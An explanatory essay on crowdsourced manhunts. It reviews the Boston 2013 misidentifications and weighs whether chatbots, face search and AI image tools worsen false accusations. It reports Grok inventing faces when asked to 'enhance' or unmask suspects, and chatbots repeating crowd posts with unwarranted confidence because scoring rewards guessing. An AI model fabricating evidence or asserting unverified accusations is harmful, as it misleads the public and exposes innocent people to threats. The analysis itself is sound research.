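# Whether AI tools worsen or dampen errors in crowdsourced manhunts

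## Crowdsourced manhunts and how they go wrong without AI

A crowdsourced manhunt is an effort by many uncoordinated members of the public to identify a suspect online, usually in the hours and days after a bombing, a shooting or a riot. They work from sources such as press photographs, bystanders' video, police appeals and old social media profiles. Some of these efforts help the police, but others end in a wrong-person identification, a public claim that a named or pictured person committed an act that someone else committed. Scholars also call the activity "digilantism" or "web-sleuthing", according to *Sedition Hunters* (Yu, Venkatagiri and colleagues, 2023), a study of the amateurs who traced rioters from the 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

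People who join a crowdsourced manhunt can now ask a chatbot who did it, use software to sharpen a blurred picture, or search for a stranger's face in a large index of photographs. They can also ask a chatbot whether an accusation is true. It is not obvious whether these tools lead to more false accusations or fewer, and to find out, we need to know how badly crowds did before they had them.

Mukhopadhyay, Venkatagiri and Luther (2024), in *OSINT Research Studios*, sort crowd investigations by who runs them. Professionals direct a top-down investigation, amateurs drive a bottom-up one, and in a hybrid the experts lead a crowd. Most crowdsourced manhunts are bottom-up. They pass through four stages, which overlap a good deal in practice:

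1. Gathering material. People collect pictures, video, police messages and eyewitness accounts.
2. Proposing a name. Someone says that a particular person looks like the suspect, or fits some other clue.
3. Spreading it. Other users, and sometimes journalists, repeat the name to people who never saw the original reasoning.
4. Correcting it. Users, reporters or officials say that the name is wrong.

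According to Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, professional open-source investigators discover, verify and archive information before they report it, while people in bottom-up hunts share it before validating and analysing it. Strangers therefore tend to read a name before anyone has checked it. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues list misidentification and doxxing (publishing someone's private details) among the results.

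### Boston, April 2013

At 2:49 p.m. on 15 April 2013, two bombs exploded near the finish line of the Boston Marathon, killing three people and injuring 264. *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes* (Starbird, Maddock and colleagues, 2014) is the fullest account of what happened on Twitter (now X), and is based on about 10.6 million tweets collected over the six days after the bombing.

After the FBI released images of dark, exploded backpacks, users of Reddit and 4chan began, without being asked, to search photographs of the scene for people wearing something similar. Two men in matching caps, trousers and boots drew particular attention and became central to a theory that the US government had staged the attack. Dark backpacks are common at a marathon, so this method was bound to produce suspects. *How Digital Communities Cope*, an essay on the Boston hunt, explains the search's appeal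 as a way of coping that let people feel some control over a chaotic event.

On 18 April at 5:10 p.m. the FBI published grainy photographs and surveillance video of two men and asked the public to identify them. Sunil Tripathi, a 22-year-old student at Brown University, had been missing since 16 March, and his family had spent the weeks before the bombing publicising his disappearance on social media and in the press. Within a few hours of the FBI's appeal, several Twitter users said he looked like "Suspect #2". The most prominent was a former high school classmate, who posted at 7:39 p.m. Reddit users then started a thread about the supposed connection.

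From 8 p.m. to 2 a.m., only about one to three tweets a minute linked Tripathi to the bombing, by Starbird and colleagues' count, and most were openly speculative. Meanwhile, a shooting on the campus of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set off a police chase that led to a gun battle in the suburb of Watertown. At about 2:43 a.m., a Twitter user announced that the Boston police had identified two suspects and that Tripathi was the second. Seven minutes later, another user repeated this and credited the police scanner, the radio traffic that the public can listen to. Both statements were false, but the number of false tweets per ten minutes jumped from 40 to 4,690 between 2:40 and 3 a.m. Some traditional news outlets also passed the name along on Twitter.

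No new evidence about Tripathi had appeared in those twenty minutes, but the claim had gained authority. A resemblance that a few people thought they saw was now presented as a police finding, soon with journalists' names attached. Starbird and colleagues point out that a retweeted message loses its tie to the original author, time and context, which makes it hard for later readers to check. Slow official channels make this worse. *Keeping Up with the Tweet-dashians*, a study of rumours in crises, describes how people may put more trust in informal information when official sources are silent, and how some users care more about being first than about being right. Silverman (2015), in *Lies, Damn Lies, and Viral Content*, found that news organisations often helped spread unverified claims when they should have been checking them.

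Shortly before 7 a.m. on 19 April, the FBI and news outlets named Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev as the suspects, which all but stopped the false tweets about Tripathi within a few hours. Police arrested Dzhokhar, the surviving brother, that evening. On 23 April, news broke that Tripathi's body had been found. He had died weeks before the bombing. His family, already searching for their missing son, had spent a night watching strangers call him a terrorist. The Boston crowd misidentified others too, and Yu and colleagues put the total number of misidentifications at four.

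### Counting false posts and corrections

Before the Boston Marathon bombing, Mendoza and colleagues had studied Twitter after the 2010 earthquake in Chile and found about one correction for every false post, which suggested that a large enough crowd might correct its own errors. Starbird and colleagues tested this idea on three false rumours about the bombing. They collected tweets containing certain keywords, read each distinct tweet, and coded it as misinformation, correction or other.

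| False rumour | False tweets | Corrections | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A girl died while running the marathon | 90,668 | 2,046 | 44 to 1 |
| US forces or security contractors did it | 3,793 | 212 | 18 to 1 |
| Sunil Tripathi was a bomber | 22,819 | 4,485 | 5 to 1 |

Corrections appeared for every rumour and tended to rise and fall with the false posts, but they came later and were far fewer. The first two rumours also kept circulating at a low level after people had stopped correcting them.

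The Tripathi ratio is the best of the three, but it probably overstates how well the crowd corrected itself. Many corrections came after the accusation had faded, from users drawing lessons about the dangers of speculation. The ratio counts these the same as corrections posted at 3 a.m., when they might have stopped somebody from passing the name on. How much the crowd did to end the rumour is also unclear. Starbird and colleagues write that corrections overtook false posts soon after the official announcement, but also that they had begun to do so before it, and a gap in the data prevents a full reconstruction. The totals are low as well, because collection was capped at 50 tweets a second at busy times and the keyword search found only tweets containing Tripathi's first or last name.

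Other work from the period is mixed. *Towards Detecting Rumours in Social Media* (2015) sets the Boston ratios beside research by Procter and colleagues on the 2011 riots in England, where Twitter users did debunk false rumours but could be slow about it, and concludes that nobody can rely on self-correction in all circumstances. Security Magazine's *During Disasters, Active Twitter Users Likely to Spread Falsehoods* reports on a study of four false rumours, two from Boston and two from Hurricane Sandy, in which 86 to 91 percent of active users spread the falsehood. (That figure makes sense only for people who engaged with those rumours, not for everyone on the site.)

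A firm official denial can work much better. *The Twittersphere does listen to the voice of reason* (University of Washington, 2016) describes a rumour in which users retweeted a police account's denial so heavily that few tweets repeated the rumour afterwards. But this depends on someone being available to respond. The same research team tracked a false report in January 2015 that a WestJet flight had been hijacked, which drew more than 27,000 tweets. It was a Saturday and no communications employee was officially on duty, but a member of the airline's social media team happened to spot the rumour from home about 20 minutes after it surfaced.

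Counting posts also leaves out who read them. American Journalism Review (2014) described RumorLens, a tool that estimates how many people a rumour reached, how many its correction reached, and how much the two audiences overlap. In several cases the correction had a large audience, but almost nobody in it had received the rumour. In *How Information Snowballs*, Arif, Shanahan and colleagues similarly argue that the size of the exposed population is a vital part of understanding a rumour. Even one correction for every accusation would help little if the corrections went to people who had never heard the accusation.

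Later research studied the people who correct rumours. Starbird (2016), in *Unpacking the Self-Correcting Crowd*, recalled that the original plan had been for software to detect false rumours by watching for the crowd's challenges. If challenges are few and late, as in Boston, the software would detect rumours late too. Arif, Robinson and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at the Self-Correcting Crowd*, examined the corrections themselves. Arif's wider doctoral research, *Troubling Matters*, combined large Twitter datasets with interviews to study how users correct misinformation and why they make the choices they do. Corrections depend on people deciding that they are worth posting, which the Boston ratios cannot capture. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues cite Arif's work as evidence that scattered crowds can debunk rumours effectively. This is compatible with the Boston figures, because a crowd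 can produce the right answer and still produce five wrong posts for each right one.

How long a false accusation lasts seems to depend on how useful it is to the people spreading it. Another wrong suspect in Boston was a Saudi man whom the FBI had questioned and the authorities had cleared by 18 April. In *Rumors in Retweet*, DeVerna, Guess and colleagues (2022) collected 77,147 tweets from 43,027 users that referred to the rumour about him. The rumour's share of Boston tweets fell sharply when the Tsarnaevs were named, then rebounded within days. Political leaning could be estimated for 53 percent of the users. Among conservatives, the largest spikes came after the correction, while among liberals the rumour generally stayed below half a percent of Boston tweets.

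DeVerna and colleagues draw on an old theory by the psychologists Allport and Postman, in which the intensity of a rumour is how much people care multiplied by how ambiguous the facts are, so there is no rumour if either is zero. The announcement of 19 April should have brought the ambiguity close to zero for both men. It stopped the rumour about Tripathi but held off the one about the Saudi man for only a few days, plausibly because accusing him, unlike accusing Tripathi, fitted a political story that some people wanted to keep telling.

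### When the police start it

Police can also misidentify suspects, as amateurs did in Boston. On 2 September 2024, gunfire at the West Indian American Day parade in Brooklyn killed one person and wounded four others. Seventeen days later, the New York Police Department posted a surveillance photograph of a 15-year-old boy on its social media accounts and stated that he had "discharged a firearm" there. The boy, Camden Lee, had nothing to do with the shooting. He told his story to the Associated Press reporter Jake Offenhartz, who gives the details in *A 15-year-old went to a parade in Brooklyn* (2025).

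The photograph was clear, unlike the FBI's pictures in Boston, but it showed the wrong person. Just after the shooting, a police chief had described the gunman as a slim man in his twenties wearing a paint-stained brown shirt and a bandana. Lee wore neither in the picture. The following week, detectives met Lee, his mother and his lawyer. The family and the lawyer say the detectives told them he was not a suspect. The department then took the photograph down from X and Instagram without announcing that it had made a mistake. It remains unclear why the department picked him out. Offenhartz reports no use of AI.

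By then the department had sent the picture to newspapers and television stations. A senior police official later urged some outlets to stop using it, but did so off the record, so their editors could not tell readers why they had removed it. In December the police raised the reward for information to $10,000 and left the photograph out of the announcement, but many outlets ran it anyway. Meanwhile, online sleuths had found Lee's social media accounts and sent him death threats. His mother moved the family out of the city for a time, and he missed weeks of school. When Offenhartz interviewed him months later, his mother was still timing his trips to the corner shop.

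Here the police gathered the material and made the accusation, the crowd identified the boy, the press did much to spread the claim, and nobody properly corrected it. Deleting a post doesn't change what people who saw it believe. DiResta's *The Rumor Mill and the Propaganda Machine* describes amateurs who also deleted their posts, quietly removing accusations against an innocent student once the police named someone else. In Brooklyn, no other name had emerged to draw attention away from Lee's picture, as the Tsarnaevs' names had done for Tripathi.

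People other than the police also make mistakes offline. First Draft's *The collateral damage of social newsgathering* recounts how an airline passenger was mistaken for the man who had hijacked his plane. The passenger thought the confusion had started with the cabin crew and a seating plan. Anyone assigning blame to online crowds, or to the software they use, has to exclude errors like these first.

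### Where AI enters, and what would count as worse

People now use four kinds of AI tool in this process. They use image editors at the gathering stage. AI enhancement uses a generative model to sharpen or complete a picture, which adds invented detail, and AI unmasking invents the part of a face that a mask hides. Users circulated pictures altered in these ways after the Charlie Kirk and Minneapolis shootings. Face search compares one face with a large index of photographs and returns the closest matches, which helps people move from gathering to proposing a name. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok can affect three stages. A user may ask one who did it and get a name. Grok also replies in public threads on X, so its answers can spread a name to onlookers. A user who asks whether an accusation is true may get a correction or a hedge, meaning an answer that states uncertainty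 or declines to name anyone. AI note writers, used at the correcting stage, are automated accounts that propose entries for Community Notes, the system on X in which volunteers write and rate corrections.

The question is whether these tools make a manhunt worse than the same event would have been without them. "Worse" can mean four different things:

1. More false names appear. In Boston the count was four.
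2. More people see them. Post counts are only a rough stand-in for this.
3. The names last longer. Tripathi's lasted one night as a live accusation, the Saudi man's came back after it had collapsed, and Lee's photograph was still circulating months later.
4. More harm follows, such as threats, lost schooling, or a family leaving home.

The number of false accusations, how many people see them and how long they circulate need not change together. A face search might return a dozen false names that hardly anyone sees, while a chatbot that repeats one wrong name to thousands of people adds no new false names but greatly increases the number of people who see that one. AI-written corrections could shorten the time an accusation circulates without preventing any accusations.

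A count of false names would also miss the difference between a guess and a flat assertion. In *Keeping Rumors in Proportion*, Krafft and Spiro (2019) propose judging a rumour by whether it has grown more than the uncertainty of the evidence warrants, not only by whether it is false. By that standard, the handful of 8 p.m. tweets about a resemblance was a much smaller failure than the thousands at 3 a.m. announcing a police identification. The same test could be applied to a chatbot's answer.

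It is hard to measure how AI changes any of this, because each attack happens only once, either with chatbots or without them. Comparing old cases with new ones doesn't solve this, because much else changed between 2013 and the mid-2020s. Twitter got a new owner, a new name, different moderation and a volunteer correction system, and researchers lost much of their cheap access to its data. The cases without AI also vary enormously. Three rumours about a single bombing, on one platform in one week, produced ratios from 5 to 1 up to 44 to 1. To detect an effect of AI amid that much variation, either the effect would have to be very large or researchers would need many more events than they have.

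A collection of known cases will lean towards chatbot failures, because a chatbot that names an innocent person in a public thread leaves a screenshot and perhaps a news story, while one that talks somebody out of posting an accusation leaves no record. Private conversations also hide errors, which pushes the other way. Even a documented AI error may have replaced a human one. In Boston, a former classmate, a Reddit thread and two confident tweets were enough to produce a false name without AI, and a crowd that gets one from a chatbot today might have found one on its own the same day.

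No study appears to have attempted the full comparison for a real manhunt. Researchers could get closer to it by looking at what happened to accusations when a chatbot went offline during a breaking story, or by staging a hunt with a known culprit and giving AI tools to a random half of the participants. The staged hunt would give a decent estimate of how many false names appear, but it would reveal very little about harm, since nobody could ethically expose a real person to the accusations.

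## What theory predicts when AI joins the crowd

Nobody has yet staged a crowdsourced manhunt with AI tools, so predictions about their effect have to come from theory about how crowds reason and how chatbots behave. There are respectable arguments both that AI would worsen errors and that it would dampen them.

### The two arguments

The case that AI makes wrong-person identifications worse has four premises:

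1. AI makes it cheaper to propose a name. To think of Sunil Tripathi, someone in Boston had to have known him or followed the news of his disappearance. Today anyone can ask a chatbot.
2. Chatbots phrase guesses as fluently as facts, so the wording gives a reader little idea of how weak a guess is.
3. AI tools produce things that look like evidence. An enhanced picture can pass for a better photograph, and a face search returns real people, whether or not any of them is the suspect.
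4. A chatbot that searches the web or a social platform repeats what the crowd has already posted, but readers take its answer for a separate opinion.

If these hold, a hunt with AI should produce more false names, and each name should look better supported than it is.

The case that AI dampens errors also has four:

1. AI makes it cheaper to check a name. Few people will read through hours of police statements to test a stranger's accusation, but many will type a question.
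2. A chatbot can hedge when an excited user would not.
3. A chatbot can point out how rarely a lookalike turns out to be the culprit, which is easy to forget in the middle of a hunt.
4. A chatbot can find contrary evidence, such as an alibi or an official denial. Sometimes this evidence is already public, like the police chief's description of the gunman in Camden Lee's case.

All eight premises could be true at once, since the same chatbot can name a stranger as the suspect for one user and clear him for another. The two sides disagree about which effects are larger.

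One reason to expect AI to dampen errors is that proposing a name already took only a single post in 2013. Checking a name was slow work that few people did, as the Boston ratios suggest. If AI makes both easier, it should increase checking more, because effort was the main thing limiting it. But this assumes that people want to know the answer, and those who revived the rumour about the Saudi man in Boston presumably already had a way to look him up.

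The argument that AI dampens errors is also mostly about chatbots. None of its premises explains how an image editor would reduce errors, so the theoretical arguments about AI enhancement and AI unmasking almost all suggest that these tools worsen them.

### Independent errors and information cascades

Crowds can judge very accurately, but only when their members err independently. Suppose one of two suspects is guilty, and each person has a private clue that points to the right one 70 percent of the time. If 101 people vote without consulting each other, the majority picks the wrong suspect less than once in 10,000 tries, because people with good clues almost always outnumber people with misleading ones. But if all 101 look at the same blurred photograph, and the blur makes an innocent man resemble the culprit, they all make the same mistake, so their votes are worth about as much as one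 person's.

Now suppose they hold separate clues but post their votes in turn, after seeing the earlier posts. The first two people go by their own clues. If both name the same man, the third should name him too, even if her own clue points to the other suspect, because two clues outweigh one. The fourth person therefore learns nothing from her post. He is in the same position she was, and so is everyone after him. This is an information cascade, in which each person reasonably follows the earlier choices whatever their own information suggests. The first two clues are both wrong 9 percent of the time and both right 49 percent of the time. When they disagree, they cancel out and the process starts again. About 16 percent of these crowds settle on the wrong man, and adding more people doesn't lower that share.

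Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024) review thirty years of this research in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*. They write that watching others can pool information efficiently, but a cascade can block learning completely. They also describe mass behaviour as fragile. In the example, thousands of votes may rest on two clues, so one solid piece of public news is enough to overturn them. Something like this happened to the Tripathi rumour when the FBI named the Tsarnaevs.

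Unlike the model, real hunts have thousands of possible suspects, and people can post their reasons as well as their conclusions. But retweets tend to drop the reasons, and cascades depend on people seeing conclusions without reasons. A chatbot could restore the missing information by reading a thread and reporting, for example, that its 400 posts all went back to one classmate's remark. It could also just count the posts and report that many people had identified the man.

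An AI answer's effect on the crowd depends on whether it gets posted. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) points out that social influence need not lead to a cascade without a feedback loop, and that whether a cascade corrects itself depends on how strong the influence is relative to independent judgement. Grok's public replies can complete such a loop, because Grok draws on posts to write a reply, and its answer to the next person who asks may draw on that reply. A private chat completes the loop only if the user posts the chatbot's answer.

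Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, model a similar loop mathematically. They start from a standard setup in which each person begins with one noisy private signal and then repeatedly averages the beliefs of the people they listen to. They add an AI system whose output blends its own previous output with a weighted average of everybody's current beliefs, and people mix that output into their own views. The researchers then compare the group's final shared belief with the plain average of all the original signals, which is the best the group could have done.

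If an AI system updates slowly, some ways of weighting people's beliefs improve learning across a broad range of social networks, but practically none do if it updates too quickly, because it keeps taking in beliefs it has already shaped. Systems that each draw on a local or specialised group improve learning even when they update fast.

The model describes AI systems that train on people's beliefs, but a chatbot that reads live posts before every answer looks like an extreme case of fast updating. That supports the view that AI worsens errors. But in the model, no outside information arrives after the start and the AI system draws only on people's beliefs, so it can't look up an alibi or a police statement. The argument that AI dampens errors depends mainly on chatbots making such checks. The model is therefore a good guide to a chatbot that only summarises the crowd, but a poor one if the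 chatbot consults anything else.

### A worked example on shared sources

A numerical example shows the difference between repeating evidence and adding to it. Suppose 10,000 people were near an attack and one of them did it. Before any clues, each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being guilty. Then someone notices a man in a jacket like the attacker's, which a guilty person is 100 times more likely to be wearing than an innocent one.

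If the clue is certain to fit the guilty man and also fits about 1 in 100 of the 9,999 innocent people, then about 100 innocent people fit it too. A man who fits the clue therefore has about a 1 in 101 chance of being guilty, or 1 percent.

Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds of guilt by its strength. The odds start at 1 to 9,999, and the jacket raises them to 100 to 9,999. Suppose a witness who has not seen the posts picks out the same man, and that this is 20 times more likely if he is guilty than if he is innocent. The odds become 2,000 to 9,999, a probability of about 17 percent, so the man is still about five times more likely to be innocent than guilty.

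Suppose that instead of the witness there is a chatbot whose answer, based on the posts about the jacket, is that the man appears to be the suspect. The posts would be there whether or not he was guilty, so the chatbot would give the same answer either way, and that answer leaves the odds unchanged. A reader who mistakes it for a second witness will multiply the odds by 20, and will do so again for every other chatbot that uses the same posts.

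| Evidence so far | Actual chance of guilt | Belief of a reader who counts each chatbot as a witness |
|---|---|---|
| The jacket | 1% | 1% |
| One chatbot repeats the posts | 1% | 17% |
| A second chatbot repeats them | 1% | 80% |
| A third chatbot repeats them | 1% | 99% |

Three chatbots can move a reader from near certainty that a man is innocent to near certainty that he is guilty, even though no one has learned anything new. By the same arithmetic, a chatbot could help clear him by finding new evidence. Suppose his chance of guilt were 17 percent and a chatbot found a record placing him in another city. If such a record were 50 times more likely to exist if he were innocent, his chance of guilt would fall to 0.4 percent.

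The figures are made up, and they probably overstate the crowd's accuracy because they assume that the culprit is among the 10,000 people and that nobody exaggerates how well the clue fits. Tripathi was already dead, so he was never in the pool.

Many real sources fall between a pure copy and an independent witness, such as a chatbot that has read both the posts and a news report. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives a formula from earlier work for sources whose errors follow a bell curve and are equally correlated. If the correlation between any two sources' errors is r, then k sources are worth k/[1 + (k − 1)r] independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten sources are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of sources can be worth more than 2. Clues in a manhunt don't follow a bell curve, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that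 additional sources stop adding much information quite early.

### Do people and chatbots notice copies?

The table matters because readers can fail to discount repeated claims. *The Illusion of Consensus* reports four experiments in which participants were as confident in a conclusion when all the agreement came from one primary source as when it came from several independent ones. This held even when they had just said that independent agreement was more believable.

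Chatbots can make the same mistake when they read a thread. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), phi4 and Gemini Pro chose "Unsure" after a single news report when they had that option, but switched to "True" after seeing copies of the report. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models generally prefer credible sources, but that repetition can reverse this preference and prompt instructions don't sufficiently fix the problem. Models can also recognise the more reliable source but give its track record little weight. In *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), three Qwen models identified the source with the better track record 99 to 100 percent of the time, but swapping the track records moved their decisions by at most 4 percentage points.

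*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models adopt a source's error more often when it matches a wrong answer they already find plausible. This is particularly worrying for manhunts, where a lookalike with a matching jacket is a plausible wrong answer. The paper also warns that several AI systems that share a model family, search index or tool may supply much less independent information than one would expect from their number, so asking three such chatbots may be little better than asking one.

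One remedy is to tell the model to count each source once, but this helps only if someone knows which reports are copies, and a breaking-news thread doesn't identify them. Shao and colleagues tested the instruction with puzzles in which two sources each issued three reports and the prompt stated how closely the reports depended on each other. When each source's reports erred independently, the instruction made Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol less accurate because they followed it and discarded good evidence. It also made the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when the reports were independent, but more accurate when they were copies.

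Software that removes copies has similar problems. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, a detector that looked for similar text failed to catch any article that a language model had rewritten, so an accusation that users have reworded with a chatbot could pass for a new report. With copies removed, one model, Llama 3.2, also accepted true claims 10 percentage points less often, because repetition had led it to accept those too. In a manhunt, a chatbot with this defence might be slower to accept the culprit's real name when dozens of outlets repeat one police announcement.

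### The incentive to guess

The dampening argument depends on chatbots hedging when the evidence is thin. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why chatbots might not hedge. They asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Part of Kalai and colleagues' explanation concerns the initial training on large amounts of text. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't seen enough of them cannot work them out, but they show that this training still tends to make it produce plausible falsehoods. The name of someone who carried out an attack an hour ago is not in the training data, so the chatbot has to find it by searching or admit that it doesn't know.

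The other part of the explanation is how models are tested. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Naming the man in the jacket earns 0.01 points on average, compared with zero for declining to name anyone. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On this account, developers who tune their models to do well on such tests will produce models that present guesses as answers.

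Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. With a threshold of 90 percent, a wrong answer loses nine points. Even the man whom a witness had independently picked out has only a 17 percent chance of being the right one. Naming him would lose about 7.3 points on average, so a model optimized for its score would decline to name him.

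Kalai and colleagues note that search reduces hallucinations, but that the usual scoring still rewards a guess when a search fails to settle the question. This fits the first hours after an attack fairly well. They also concede that their scheme treats all errors alike, so a wrong birthday is penalized as much as a false accusation of murder.

Benchmarks are only one influence on a chatbot, however. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that changing them would affect which models developers choose to release, but would affect training only where the benchmark also serves as training data. Developers have other reasons to stop a chatbot naming suspects, including libel claims and bad press, and they can train for caution directly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for saying "I don't know" can significantly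 reduce wrong answers without badly harming performance, especially in larger models. This training relies on questions whose answers a computer can verify, such as maths problems, and it's unclear how well the habit would transfer to breaking news. Still, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of Kalai and colleagues' paper, rightly points out that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can always abstain. The incentive argument explains a tendency to guess, but it does not predict how often a given chatbot will name an innocent person, which audits have to measure.

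Getting a model to abstain is also easier than getting it to abstain at the right times. Moon (2026) tested the proposed scoring rule on small open models in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. At a threshold of 75 percent, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the option to abstain affected the models' behavior far more than the required level of confidence did. Larger models may do better. Moon reports that the four leading models in Kalai and colleagues' tests abstained more as the threshold rose, though at 75 and 90 percent they would still have scored higher by never answering.

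In a manhunt, a chatbot that hedged on everything would be safer than one that guessed, but it would lose much of the expected benefit of using AI to dampen errors. If it had answered "this remains unconfirmed" both before and after the FBI named the Tsarnaevs, it would have accused nobody, but it would not have helped clear Tripathi.

### Predictions that separate the two arguments

Several observations would favour one argument over the other:

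1. Before the police name anyone, chatbots that behave as the incentive argument expects will often supply a name when a user asks who did it. On the dampening account they will mostly hedge, and will stop hedging once good evidence arrives. A chatbot that hedges equally at both times fits neither account.
2. If researchers add ten reposts of an accusation to the material that a chatbot reads, and no new evidence, its answer should stay the same if it can tell copies from confirmations. If it mainly echoes the crowd, it should become more confident.
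3. When an alibi or an official denial appears, a chatbot that looks for contrary evidence should change its answer before most of the crowd does. One that summarises posts should change only after the posts have.
4. People who work from the same AI-enhanced picture should agree with each other more than people who work from the original, but be right no more often, because they share the same invented details.
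5. Readers who see a chatbot repeat an accusation should believe it more if they take the chatbot for an independent source, and about as much as before if they realise that it has read the same posts. If the chatbot hedges, the dampening argument needs their belief to fall.
6. Cheap proposals should increase the number of different innocent people whom a crowd names. Reliance on one shared chatbot should do the reverse and concentrate more accusers on fewer people. Both would count as worsening. If dampening wins, both the number of names and the number of accusers should fall.
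7. When a widely used chatbot goes offline during a hunt, false accusations should make up a smaller share of posts if it had been feeding them, and a larger share if it had been talking people out of them.

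## Case reports of AI-altered suspect images

There is little theoretical reason to expect image editors to reduce errors. Since September 2025, journalists and fact-checkers have documented AI-altered pictures after at least six widely followed shootings and abductions, enough cases to see the pictures' effects in practice.

Cooper and Farid (2026), in *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification*, write that the facial features AI unmasking invents are statistical guesses. The altered image keeps most of the suspect's clothes and surroundings, so it looks like a better photograph of the same man.

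### The Kirk shooting, September 2025

On 10 September 2025, a gunman killed the right-wing activist Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University. The next day the FBI released security camera pictures of a "person of interest" and asked the public to help identify him. According to DW's *Fact check* (2025), the FBI put out six stills before the arrest. Only one showed the man's face from the front, and he was wearing a cap and sunglasses.

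That same day, several X users asked Grok to enhance the stills. PolitiFact's *Image altered by AI led to false claims about shooter* reports that Grok created images of a different person. The mistakes are easiest to see by comparing his clothes with the original. Grok turned the US flag on his shirt into a white patch with random shapes and changed the outline of his sunglasses. The version that DW examined also added a watch, gibberish on his cap and a bystander in black trousers. When one user asked for better quality, Grok returned a lookalike of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president. Since Grok failed to copy a shirt that was visible in the stills, there was little reason to trust how it filled in the hidden parts of his face.

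(DW made a similar picture with ChatGPT to show how easily it can be done, but neither DW nor PolitiFact reports that users circulated one from ChatGPT.)

The sheriff's office of Washington County, Utah, then posted one of the Grok pictures on Facebook, with Grok's watermark still on it, and called it a "much clearer image of the suspect". It later edited the post to say that the picture appeared to be AI-enhanced. Like the false reports from the Boston police scanner, the picture had gained official authority without any new evidence that it was accurate.

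On 12 September, the authorities announced that they had arrested Tyler Robinson, a 22-year-old from Utah, and released his mugshot. Users on TikTok and X compared it with the AI face, which was not a photograph of anybody, and concluded from real differences in the mouth, chin and nose that the FBI had the wrong man. Some of them used pictures that the activist Laura Loomer had made with Grok, according to Gizmodo's *World’s Dumbest People Think They Can Solve the Nancy Guthrie Ransom Case* (2026).

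In Boston, people accused an innocent man, whereas here a false face discredited an identification that the police had made on other grounds. Suppose the police evidence makes a suspect 99 times more likely to be guilty than innocent. A user takes the AI face for a real photograph of the culprit, sees that it doesn't match the suspect, and reckons that such a mismatch is 200 times more likely if the suspect is innocent. The user's estimate of the odds that the suspect is guilty then falls from 99:1 to 99:200, or a 33 percent chance. But an invented face would probably have failed to match whoever the police arrested, so the mismatch is almost no evidence of innocence, and the real chance of guilt is still about 99 percent.

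The effect matters because an official identification all but ended the accusations against Sunil Tripathi in Boston. People who have studied a false face for a day have a reason to reject such an identification, and perhaps to keep looking for the "real" culprit. Neither DW nor PolitiFact reports that users settled on another suspect in place of Robinson.

The number of people the picture persuaded is much less certain, since neither fact check gives view counts for the wrong-man claims. In Boston, a theory that the government had staged the attack arose without AI, and people who already distrusted the FBI might have found some other discrepancy. Still, the TikTok user whom PolitiFact quotes went through the AI face feature by feature, so the picture does seem to have been the reason some people believed the claim. The case also fits the prediction that people who work from one enhanced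 picture will agree with each other without being right more often, although nobody compared them with people who had seen only the FBI's stills.

### The Good shooting, January 2026

On 7 January 2026, an agent of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US deportation agency, shot and killed Renee Good, 37, in her car in Minneapolis. Associated Press' *FACT FOCUS* (2026) confirms that bystanders' video showed the agent only with a mask over the lower half of his face.

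X users uploaded frames from the video and asked Grok to remove the agent's mask, and it did. Lead Stories (2026) traced the resulting pictures to Grok and to screenshots of the agent. Several versions circulated. Tuquero (2026), in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, describes one with the man pointing with one hand, another with him smiling, and another with both his hands on his phone.

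People used these pictures like wanted posters. One X post asked, "Has anyone seen this guy?" A Facebook post told anyone who recognised him to call the Minneapolis police. The head of an anti-Trump political committee posted the AI pictures with the words "We need his name". AFP's *After Minneapolis shooting, social media became flooded with AI fabrications* reports that his post had more than 1.3 million views. He later said that he had deleted the post after learning that the pictures were AI, but AFP found it still visible.

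AFP also cites NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, which identified four AI-generated falsehoods about the shooting with a combined 4.24 million views on X, Instagram, Threads and TikTok. This total doesn't show how many people saw the false face, because AFP doesn't break it down by falsehood, and AI fakes about the shooting also included pictures of the victim. It also doesn't show how far the accusation spread, and the post with 1.3 million views asked for a name but didn't supply one.

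By late that Wednesday, the face was circulating with the name Steve Grove, according to NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026). Thompson (2026), in *Fact Check*, found a Facebook post from 7 January that paired the two and told readers to demand Grove's prosecution. At least two men with roughly that name came under attack the following day.

Steven Grove, who owns a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, woke on 8 January to find his Facebook pages full of accusations. He told a local newspaper that he never goes by "Steve", doesn't work for ICE, wasn't in Minnesota and has 20 inches of hair. Hillis (2026), in *False Identification of ICE Shooter as “Steve Grove” Targets Unrelated Individuals*, reports threats against him and his family. Meta removed his personal Facebook account and rejected his appeal, which left him with one fewer way to answer the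 accusations.

The other man, Steve Grove, is the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune, the main newspaper in Minneapolis. He later wrote that one user had proposed finding "his address and whole history", and that thousands of similar or harsher posts followed. His newspaper called this a "coordinated online disinformation campaign", though none of the reports on the case includes evidence of coordination.

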